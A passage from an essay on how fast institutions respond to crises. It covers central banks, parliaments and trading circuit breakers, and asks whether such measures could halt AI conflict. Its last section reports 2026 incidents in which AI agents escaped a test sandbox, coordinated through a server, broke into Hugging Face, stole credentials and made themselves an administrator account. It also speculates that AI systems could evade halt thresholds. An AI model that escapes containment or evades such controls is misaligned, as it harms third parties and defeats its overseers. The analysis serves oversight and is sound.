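Eijking warns that such systems shift influence from doctors and scientists who know the case to the staff who coordinate the data. A single risk rating leaves little room for experts who disagree, and the organisation picks its experts from its own network because it has no time to look further. The food programme also comes to depend on the companies that make the equipment. With fewer checks, a quick assessment can make officials overconfident, and Eijking fears an "illusion of control". A fast assessment also achieves little if states withhold what they know, as China did about the early spread of Covid-19.

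In a summary for the British International Studies Association, he accepts that organisations should act as quickly as possible in a humanitarian disaster. His argument rests on official documents about two organisations, and he doesn't identify a case in which speed led to a worse decision.

The tests in Bunia came back negative within days, but they checked only for the virus that Congo's health workers expected. Confirming the actual virus took another two weeks. A procedure written in advance is fastest when the next crisis resembles the last. Conflict among AI systems would have no earlier case to base a test on, so an early test might well look for the wrong thing and come back negative.

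## Bodies that already hold the power to act: central banks and a parliament

Central banks can move faster than the IMF, which has to wait for a government to ask for a loan. They have standing authority, meaning they already hold the legal power to act when a crisis starts and need no new vote or law.

### The steps that standing authority removes

A government without such power that wants to calm a financial panic by lending to investors must first draft a bill, find a majority and get it through parliament. Officials then have to find the money, hire staff and write rules for borrowers. A central bank did most of this years earlier. The law already states what it may lend and buy, it creates the money it pays with, and its traders deal with the big banks every working day. Those traders also see when a market stops working, so the central bank recognises the problem sooner.

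A central bank can also get results before it spends anything. Suppose a bond is worth £100 to anyone who can keep it but would fetch only £70 if every owner sold at once. An owner who expects the others to sell should sell first, and if enough owners think this way, the price falls to £70. If the central bank promises to buy any number of these bonds at £90, owners no longer need to fear getting only £70. Most keep their bonds, and the bank may have to buy very few. Owners usually believe the promise because a central bank can't run out of its own currency.

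A government that announced a shutdown of dangerous AI systems would get no such help from the announcement. It would still have to carry out the shutdown, and the announcement might have warned the systems.

### The crash of October 1987

American share prices fell by about 20 per cent on Monday 19 October 1987, when several of the people who would have to respond were away. Alan Greenspan, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was travelling to Dallas to give a speech. Gerald Corrigan, the president of its New York bank, was in Caracas, and the Treasury secretary was on a flight to Europe, according to Financial History (2018). Even so, the Federal Reserve lists a conference call of its policy committee on that day and every working day until 30 October.

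Nygaard (2020), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash*, describes how the vice chairman gathered four senior officials in Washington. They watched foreign markets overnight and drafted a one-sentence statement, which Greenspan and Corrigan checked. The Federal Reserve released it at 8:41 a.m. on Tuesday, about 23 hours after markets opened on Monday, affirming its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity". It began supplying extra money to the banking system the same day, and the overnight interest rate fell from over 7.5 per cent to about 7.

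Corrigan and his aides also telephoned the heads of the big New York banks to persuade them to keep lending. Investors who had lost money on share futures owed the Chicago exchange payments about ten times the usual size, and the banks that normally financed them were nervous. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) cites a newspaper report that, after one of these calls, Citicorp's lending to securities firms reached $1.4 billion on the Tuesday, compared with $200 million to $400 million normally.

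An official's words could also make things worse. Shortly after 13:00 on the Monday, news broke that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, might discuss a brief trading halt. Traders feared that they would be unable to get out and sold faster. (Exchanges later adopted automatic halts with published thresholds.)

By Wednesday the market had regained 58 per cent of Monday's loss. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the Federal Reserve. Prices rose after the statement, fell again later that morning, and recovered for longer in the afternoon, by which time many companies had announced share buybacks. The presidential inquiry into the crash nevertheless thought there had been a real possibility of far worse consequences without the Federal Reserve.

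The Federal Reserve already had the authority to act, but it did not take every step at once. Dealers were short of certain government bonds, and the Fed owned plenty. On 22 October, three days after the crash, its committee members agreed to relax the limits on lending these bonds, according to a memo by Bernard (1987).

### March 2020

When Covid-19 spread in March 2020, investors tried to turn almost everything they owned into cash, including American government bonds, which they usually buy in a panic. Trading in those bonds began to break down around 9 March. On 12 March the Federal Reserve offered up to $1.5 trillion in short-term loans. On Sunday 15 March it cut its interest rate almost to zero and announced at least $700 billion of bond purchases, which started the next day. Markets remained unsettled, and on 23 March the Fed removed the limit on those purchases and promised for the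 first time to buy ordinary companies' bonds.

The Federal Reserve did not make its first purchase under the corporate debt programmes until 12 May, 50 days after announcing them. By then large companies were already borrowing heavily from private investors again. The Federal Reserve bought about $14 billion of corporate debt in total, although it had said the programmes could reach $750 billion.

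The promise therefore seems to have produced most of the effect. Congress also helped by passing a relief law on 27 March that included $454 billion to absorb losses on such programmes. The Federal Reserve also needed the Treasury secretary's approval to launch them, as it has for its emergency lending programmes since 2010.

### Five days in London, September 2022

On Friday 23 September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. Prices of long-term government bonds fell sharply, which raised their yield, the return a new buyer would earn. The price fall endangered funds that pension schemes used to hold such bonds with borrowed money. When the bonds lost value, lenders demanded more security, and a fund that couldn't get cash from its pension schemes in time had to sell bonds. The sales pushed prices down further,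 and lenders demanded still more security.

Cunliffe (2022), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described the sequence of events in a letter to a parliamentary committee a week after the Bank stepped in. Fund managers first raised concerns on the Friday. By Monday evening their warnings implied forced sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that usually traded £12 billion a day. Prices recovered on Tuesday morning and then fell again. That evening, several managers told the Bank that some funds would probably have to start winding up the next day.

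Bank of England staff designed a bond-buying operation overnight while talking to the Treasury. On Wednesday morning the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended action, the committee that sets interest rates was briefed, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. Late that morning the Bank announced that it would buy long-term bonds "on whatever scale is necessary", and it began buying the same day. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by more than a percentage point.

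The response came five days after the budget but less than a day after the warnings on Tuesday evening. Acting on the Friday would have been hard to justify, because investors were entitled to sell if they thought the budget was bad. For a few hours on Tuesday morning, it seemed the funds might manage without help.

Earlier work helped the staff design the operation in one night. In *Looking through a glass onion*, Hauser (2023) recalls that when he was the Bank's markets director, he and an American colleague started planning an international working group on tools for broken markets about two years before his speech, long before the crisis. The Bank had also identified these funds' borrowing as a risk in 2018. But its 2018 assessment tested pension schemes against a rise in interest rates of only one percentage point, and in September 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days.

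As in 2020, the Bank bought much less than it had offered to buy. Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, put its purchases at £19.3 billion over 13 working days, out of an initial capacity of £65 billion. The Bank had sold them all by 12 January 2023. But the first announcement was not enough, and the Bank doubled the daily limit on 10 October and added inflation-linked bonds on the 11th. That day, the gap between buying and selling prices for 30-year bonds, which widens when a market is working badly, was about five times as wide as before the budget.

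Critics objected to the end date of 14 October, which the Bank had fixed in advance. The economists Willem Buiter and Anne Sibert argued on interest.co.nz that it undermined the Bank's show of force. The Bank wanted a deadline because an open-ended promise would have given the funds less reason to reduce their debts, and because it was also trying to fight inflation. It kept to the date and the market stayed stable, but this doesn't show that a longer promise would have worked less well.

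### Silicon Valley Bank: three days and sixteen months

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected withdrawals of more than $100 billion the day after. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March.

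Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 per customer that federal insurance covers. A 1991 law allows the government to protect larger deposits if a failure threatens the whole system. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures deposits, must recommend it, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. The joint statement shows that all had done so by Sunday evening (reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023)). Customers could withdraw their money on Monday morning (Sidley's *Federal Banking Regulators Announce Full Deposit Insurance Coverage of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023)).

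The agencies announced their measures a little over three days after the run began. Because of the weekend, they had two days in which few customers of other banks could start a run, instead of the one night they would have had if Silicon Valley Bank had failed on a Tuesday.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a much less flattering review of its own supervision seven weeks later. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Six of them, from November 2021, concerned how it would find cash if customers withdrew their deposits. Supervisors still rated it satisfactory in this area, partly because they had rated it well a few months earlier and wondered whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. On 31 May 2022 they sent three urgent findings about its management, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of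 SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to commit the bank to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve called this approach "too deliberative".

Sixteen months passed between the six findings and the run. The supervisors had the legal authority to act throughout, although they usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing a rating. The evidence against the bank built up gradually, and no single day required a decision. On the weekend of the rescue, by contrast, everyone knew that a decision was needed before the banks opened on Monday. A regulator with the power to shut down AI systems might wait in the same way while reports of odd behaviour accumulated.

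The comparison with similar banks somewhat reduces the risk of hindsight bias in the review, but a fairer test would also count the banks that had many unresolved findings and survived.

### When legislators had to agree

In the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve acted faster than Congress. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The next evening the Federal Reserve used its existing powers to announce a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. It could not spend public money on buying bad mortgage investments from banks, so the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell by almost 9 per cent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, the House passed it on 3 October, and President Bush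 signed it within hours. By then the Treasury was moving towards buying shares in the banks instead, and it made the first payments on 28 October.

Greece's lenders in 2010 were other governments. Euro-area leaders promised in February to act if necessary, and Greece formally asked for help on 23 April. On 2 May finance ministers agreed on loans of €110 billion together with the IMF, and Germany's parliament approved its share on 7 May. The first euro-area money arrived on 18 May, one day before Greece had to repay a large bond. The European Central Bank announced on 10 May that it would buy government bonds from investors, and it began that day. The president of Germany's central bank publicly opposed the purchases, partly because European law forbids the European Central Bank to finance governments directly.

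| Case | Start of the clock | Until the announcement, law or agreement | Until the first money or purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 1987 | Monday's opening | about 23 hours | about a day |
| Federal Reserve loans, 2020 | 9 March, bond trading breaks down | 3 days | 3 days |
| Federal Reserve corporate purchases, 2020 | 9 March | 14 days | 64 days |
| Bank of England, 2022 | 23 September, the budget | 5 days | 5 days |
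| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 9 March, the run | over 3 days | 4 days |
| US rescue law, 2008 | 15 September, Lehman's bankruptcy | 18 days | 43 days |
| Loans to Greece, 2010 | 23 April, Greece's request | 9 days | 25 days |

The Greek row would show a much slower response if the count started with the leaders' promise in February, 96 days before the money arrived. The comparison is also a little unfair to legislators, because they were deciding whether taxpayers should bear large losses, and voters may reasonably want elected politicians to settle that question. Legislators can also act faster than they did in 2008. In March 2020 Congress passed its relief law, worth about $2 trillion, eight days after senators introduced the first version.

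### Seoul, 3 to 4 December 2024

South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, voted against martial law less than three hours after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it. He had made the declaration without warning late on a Tuesday evening and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Yoon had no majority in the Assembly and was in dispute with the opposition over the budget and the impeachment of officials. Published times for these events differ by a few minutes.

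| Time | Event | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December, about 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television | 0 |
| 23:00 | A military decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's | about 33 min |
| about 23:48 | Helicopters start landing special forces at the Assembly | about 1 h 20 min |
| 4 December, about 00:48 | The speaker opens the session | about 2 h 20 min |
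| about 01:01 | All 190 members present vote to demand an end to martial law | about 2 h 35 min |
| about 04:27 | Yoon announces that he will lift it, and the cabinet approves | about 6 h |

Both the president and the Assembly were using powers they already had. The constitution lets the president declare martial law by himself, but he must lift it if a majority of all 300 Assembly members asks. The Assembly had to vote, but it did not need a second chamber, a court or the president's signature.

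The vote in Seoul also needed almost no preparation, because members only had to say yes or no to a short motion, whereas Congress in 2008 had to settle who would get $700 billion and on what conditions. Most of the Korean members had made up their minds before they arrived. The leader of Yoon's own party quickly called the declaration wrong, and 18 of its members voted with the opposition.

Members of parliament knew about martial law within minutes because Yoon announced it himself on television. Phones and the internet kept working, so party leaders could summon members by message and livestream, and many lived close enough to come at once. Opposition politicians had been warning since August that Yoon might try this, and older members remembered military rule in the 1980s.

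The hardest part was getting into the chamber. Police closed the gates, and some members, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the fence. Crowds outside obstructed soldiers and vehicles, while staff inside blocked doors with furniture. The army command that controls the airspace over Seoul delayed the helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody had cleared the flight with it. Soldiers broke windows to enter the building but did not force their way into the chamber. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

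Ending martial law still required Yoon to comply with the vote. Troops began to leave the building soon afterwards, but he waited almost three and a half hours before he gave way, longer than the Assembly had taken to meet and vote. If he had refused, the Assembly would have had the law on its side but no soldiers of its own to enforce the vote.

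## Market crashes driven by trading algorithms, and how regulators responded

To end martial law in South Korea, 190 members of parliament had to reach the chamber and vote, but financial exchanges have handed some emergency decisions to software. A circuit breaker automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast, so nobody has to make that decision during the crisis. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour, tested this arrangement, and regulators have studied it in great detail.

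### 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on an electronic platform owned by the Chicago exchange company CME Group. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Their staffs reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the summary.

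Prices were already falling that day because investors feared that Greece would not repay its debts. By 14:30 New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. Its program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The group had used a mixture of manual orders and more careful programs for its last sale of this size, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time they took about 20 minutes.

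| New York time | Event | Time since the sale began |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The program starts selling | 0 |
| 14:41–14:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 per cent | 9 to 13 min |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | It falls a further 1.7 per cent | about 13 min |
| 14:45:28 | Software pauses E-mini trading | 13 min 28 s |
| 14:45:33 | Trading restarts | 13 min 33 s |
| about 14:51 | The program finishes selling | about 19 min |
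| about 15:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices | about 28 min |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop | 36 min |

High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts. These firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They then sold about 2,000 of the contracts as the price fell. With few other buyers left, they traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds before the low, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the mutual fund group's program sell faster even though there were few new buyers.

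By 14:45:28, traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. CME Group later testified that sales of 1,100 contracts took the price down 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second.

At that point, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the software was designed to pause trading if a chain of such orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders but could not complete a trade. An auction then set the reopening price at about 1,056.5, and the market rose by more than 40 points.

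Trading stopped automatically at 14:45:28, after a half-second fall that was too fast for a person to react to. CME Group's staff had already made the decision when they set the six-point limit and the five-second pause, so the system could detect the fall and stop trading in a single step.

The SEC and CFTC staffs thought the pause had given traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset. It is hard to be sure, because such a low price might have attracted buyers anyway. The mutual fund group's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the market reopened, so the price must have recovered because buyers came back, not because the sale ended.

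The pause also covered only the E-mini. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that switched off automatically when prices moved too far, and many of these switched off at about 14:45. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They wondered whether their data were wrong or the exchanges would cancel their trades, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Meanwhile, some orders met only stub quotes, prices far from market value that dealers post because they must always quote something. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

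By about 15:00 the firms had checked their systems and most prices were normal again. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 14:40. Software had stopped the fall in futures within five seconds, but people needed about a quarter of an hour to restore ordinary trading in shares.

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges had also created a circuit breaker to halt trading in all shares. It was not triggered that day because it required a fall of 10 per cent, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent.

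### How long the regulators took

| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | SEC and CFTC announce a review | same day |
| 18 May 2010 | Preliminary report | 12 days |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500 | 35 days |
| 10 September 2010 | SEC extends them to about 1,000 companies and some funds | 127 days |
| 30 September 2010 | Final report | 147 days |
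| 5 April 2011 | Exchanges propose the limit up-limit down system | 334 days |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves it as a trial | 756 days |
| 8 April 2013 | It starts operating | 1,068 days |
| 21 April 2015 | US authorities announce charges against Navinder Sarao | 1,811 days |
| 11 April 2019 | SEC makes limit up-limit down permanent | 3,262 days |

The exchanges proposed circuit breakers for individual shares within two weeks, according to the SEC's chairman, and when the SEC (2010) approved them, it expected the first to start the next day. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every exchange. The SEC already had the authority to approve such rules. It also acted 112 days before the final report, because it could limit sudden price swings without knowing exactly what had caused them.

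The new rule paused trading in a share only after its price had moved sharply. Suppose a share has been trading at about $100 and someone mistakenly offers a large block of it at any price. The block might sell for $85, and the pause that followed would protect the next seller but not the one who had just lost $15 a share. A later rule, limit up-limit down, prevents the trade itself. Software calculates a band around the average price of the last few minutes, 5 per cent on either side for most large companies, and nobody can trade outside it, so the block would sell for about $95 at worst. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

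This better system took almost three years to start, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-12* (2013) shows that the exchanges phased it in, beginning with some of the larger shares. Separate exchange companies had to write and agree on one plan, and nobody had a strong reason to hurry because the simpler circuit breakers were protecting investors in the meantime.

The system worked less well when prices moved in an unfamiliar way. On 24 August 2015 many American shares plunged at the opening, and the software halted trading more than 1,200 times, sometimes halting the same share repeatedly. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes changes the exchanges made to prevent repeated pauses, which took effect in November 2017, more than two years after the plunge. The order also cites research by the SEC's economists, which found some evidence, depending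 on the method, that limit up-limit down had reduced brief extreme price moves more than the earlier rule.

### The dispute over causes

In their report, the SEC and CFTC staffs gave the mutual fund group's sale a central role. They concluded that a large automated order can cause extreme price moves in a nervous market, especially if the program executing it ignores price and other programs react to the order. They did not name the group, though many people blamed the Kansas firm Waddell & Reed, which denied intentionally disrupting the market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the report that there was "no one culprit".

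CME Group (2010) defended the seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini trading. The seller had accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

These figures are consistent with the official finding that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45, but the two sides disagree about what to compare them with. Much of the trading consisted of high-frequency traders passing the same contracts around, which did nothing to absorb a large sale. Between 14:32 and 14:45, investors who meant to reduce their holdings for more than a few minutes sold about 80,000 contracts, while those who meant to increase theirs for that long bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was smaller than the mutual fund group's own sales, so without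 its order, buying would have slightly exceeded selling if everyone else had behaved the same. They probably would not have, so this does not prove that the order caused the crash, but it is a better measure of the order's importance than its share of total trading. CME Group also had a commercial interest in the answer, since the staffs had placed the first breakdown of the day in its market.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually on 6 May. They identified the 16 most active accounts of this kind from the previous three days' trading. On all four days, these accounts together held no more than about 4,000 contracts at a time, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As prices fell on the 6th, they bought and sold in much the same pattern as before, while slower dealers, whom the researchers call market makers, changed theirs. The high-frequency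 traders got rid of surplus contracts as usual, but this time their selling coincided with further falls. Programs doing what they do every day can apparently help to cause a crash if conditions around them change.

The study is not wholly independent of the official report, because Kirilenko had worked for the CFTC and the joint staff used an early version of the paper. Other researchers disagree about basic facts. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the mutual fund group's program never placed orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

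In April 2015 the CFTC and the Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a day trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market over five years. According to FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association, they accused him of using software to create a "false impression" of supply and demand. This practice, called spoofing, involves placing orders that the trader means to cancel before anyone accepts them. An expert witness for the CFTC wrote that Sarao's program was active on 6 May 2010 and added to the surplus of sell orders before the crash. But according to the CFTC's complaint, he switched it off at about 14:40, shortly before the steepest fall.

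*CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, a legal commentary, separated the question of whether Sarao's trading was illegal from whether it had contributed meaningfully to the crash. A court order of November 2016 required him to pay more than $38 million, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance on that day (the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016)). His admission is good evidence that he broke the law but poor evidence of what moved the market, because a defendant may accept such wording to settle a case. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that futures had not caused the crash and claimed that regulators agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the staffs' account.

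### Seconds, minutes and months

Many jumps and drops in share prices are over before a person could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for such events. To count, a price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise she is in checkmate, and argued that below roughly that duration, programs interact mainly with one another.

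Their count does not show that machines were fighting each other or that anyone suffered much harm. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes similar events to American trading rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. A large order could use up all the offers on one exchange while better offers on another went unused. Either way, people could not react in time, so only software or a change to the rules could prevent these events.

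The problem at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lasted long enough for people to intervene. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers before trading on 1 August 2012. An old program on that server started up at 9:30 and kept sending orders to the market without recording that they had already been filled. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. By then it had carried out over 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute.

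Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, the first at about 8:01, but nobody treated them as alarms. The response took more than two hours from the first email. Staff also made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old program there too. The 2010 circuit breakers helped little because they required a 10 per cent move within five minutes, and many of the prices Knight distorted changed more slowly. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, 441 days after the event.

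On 15 October 2014, prices swung suddenly in the market for US government bonds, probably the most important market in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose by about as much, with no news to account for it. Trading continued throughout. Five public bodies, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, published a joint report 271 days later, on 13 July 2015, and found no single cause. The swing was over before anyone could have decided to respond, so the 271 days measure how long officials took to report on it. Kirilenko and colleagues write that the swing revived the debate about automated markets, after a period when the Flash Crash had seemed like an isolated event.

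On the morning of 7 April 2025, a false report spread online that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. American shares gained more than $2 trillion within minutes and lost most of it again after the White House called the report fake. Programs that trade on headlines probably account for some of the speed, though it is unclear how much. The market-wide circuit breaker halts trading only after a fall, which must now reach 7 per cent, so stopping this rise depended on officials correcting the report.

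On 10 October 2025, after Trump threatened further tariffs on China, cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Many customers had traded with borrowed money, and the exchanges' software automatically closed their positions as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and forced more closures. Data firms counted about $19 billion in forced closures within a day. Cryptocurrencies trade on many exchanges in different countries, and no regulator had the power to halt trading on all of them at once.

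### Could a circuit breaker stop a conflict among AI systems?

CME Group's software could halt trading in the E-mini because a trader whose order it refuses has nowhere else to trade that contract. Shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, but one regulator oversees them all, so a common rule was possible after some delay. AI systems are more like cryptocurrencies than futures. They run in the data centres of several companies and countries, no single platform handles all their actions, and copies could be running in places their owners do not know about. A common halt would need companies in rival countries to agree, and even exchanges under the same regulator took 334 days to propose limit up-limit down.

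A circuit breaker also needs a measurement that everyone accepts. Traders may disagree about why the E-mini fell by 12.75 points, but they agree that it did. No comparable measurement exists for conflict between AI systems. Engineers might watch for unusual traffic between data centres or unexplained use of computing power, but harmless activity can produce both, so they would face false alarms, as intelligence officers watching a border do. Exchanges had trouble choosing thresholds even for prices. The threshold for the whole market was slightly too high to be of use in 2010, while the rules for individual shares caused too many halts in 2015. Exchanges can tolerate some mistakes because a five-minute pause in one share does little harm. Switching off an AI system that hospitals and power companies rely on could do far more harm, so its owners would want a higher threshold and would miss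 more real conflicts.

The effect of a pause also depends on how the participants behave. A pause in the E-mini helped because low prices gave buyers a reason to return. Rival AI systems might have no reason to become less hostile during a pause, and they could use the time to plan. They might also learn the threshold that triggers a pause and stay just below it, as traders sometimes do, or interfere with the software that applies it. Sarao showed that one person can mislead other people's programs for years.

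Exchanges could also undo part of the damage by cancelling the worst trades the same evening, an option that would not exist after an attack on a power grid.

The safeguard that probably carries over best to AI is an automatic limit, which Knight Capital lacked. The SEC found that the firm had set limits on how much of its own money it would risk but had not connected them to software that could block orders. An AI company could build an automatic limit into its own systems without asking a rival or a government, and the limit could take effect before anyone knew why a system was misbehaving. But it would restrain only the company that adopted it, and if competitors' systems kept running, that company might be reluctant to set the limit low enough to work.

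## How quickly the AI agent incidents of 2026 were noticed and acted on

In 2026 several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems while the companies that made them were training or testing them. AI agents are language models that can run commands on a computer and pursue a task without step-by-step instructions. The companies therefore had to stop programs that worked out their own next steps, whereas the program that Knight Capital's staff spent 45 minutes trying to stop was only following its code.

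Enough dates are public to time the responses. Here, discovery means the moment an organisation first noticed the activity, which may be before anyone with authority understood it. Containment means the moment the activity stopped or someone closed the way in.

### Hugging Face, May to August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, looking for help in passing the test. Most of the times below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The time of the last recorded action comes from Hugging Face's own timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

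| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get round the block on internet access, and an OpenAI team notices at about this time | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents control a shared software server and take it offline | 6 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
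| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | 2 days 10 h |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | 8 days 7 h |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 8 days 13 h |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days |
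| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a last copy of the models involved | 18 days |

Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came on the Monday, after the security team had cut network access. If the company noticed the intrusion that Monday, it took 43 to 58 hours to discover it and at most about 14 more to end it.

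Its staff then used an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, which they say took hours instead of days. They had first tried commercial models, but those models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work.

Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to the company, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. When OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert two days later, nobody connected it to the attack. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

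### Three earlier chances

OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on a server that was only supposed to supply software. On 27 June on-call staff traced suspicious traffic to the hacking test and knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July staff took the server offline. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

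According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. As at Chernobyl and on 11 September 2001, people close to the event had information that the people in charge lacked.

The decision of 27 June probably seemed more reasonable that day than it does in hindsight. A hacking test is bound to set off security alerts, and staff attributed this one to the test, much as Israeli analysts attributed the Egyptian build-up of 1973 to an exercise.

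OpenAI claims that a monitoring system it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody can test this claim, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length in that reasoning.

### How long it took to switch the agents off

In the response of 19 July, the company took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to stop the first test, although the agents were running on its own machines. In that time the agents stole more credentials, took control of an underlying machine and, at 16:48, created an administrator account for themselves. Staff deleted the account eight hours later.

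Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models that had done most of the damage. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down one more copy that staff had overlooked. That was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the models and wanted to shut them down. It now plans a system that ends a test automatically if staff do not answer an alert quickly.

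On 18 August, 29 days after it identified its agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It published its technical report eight days later.

### How fast the agents moved

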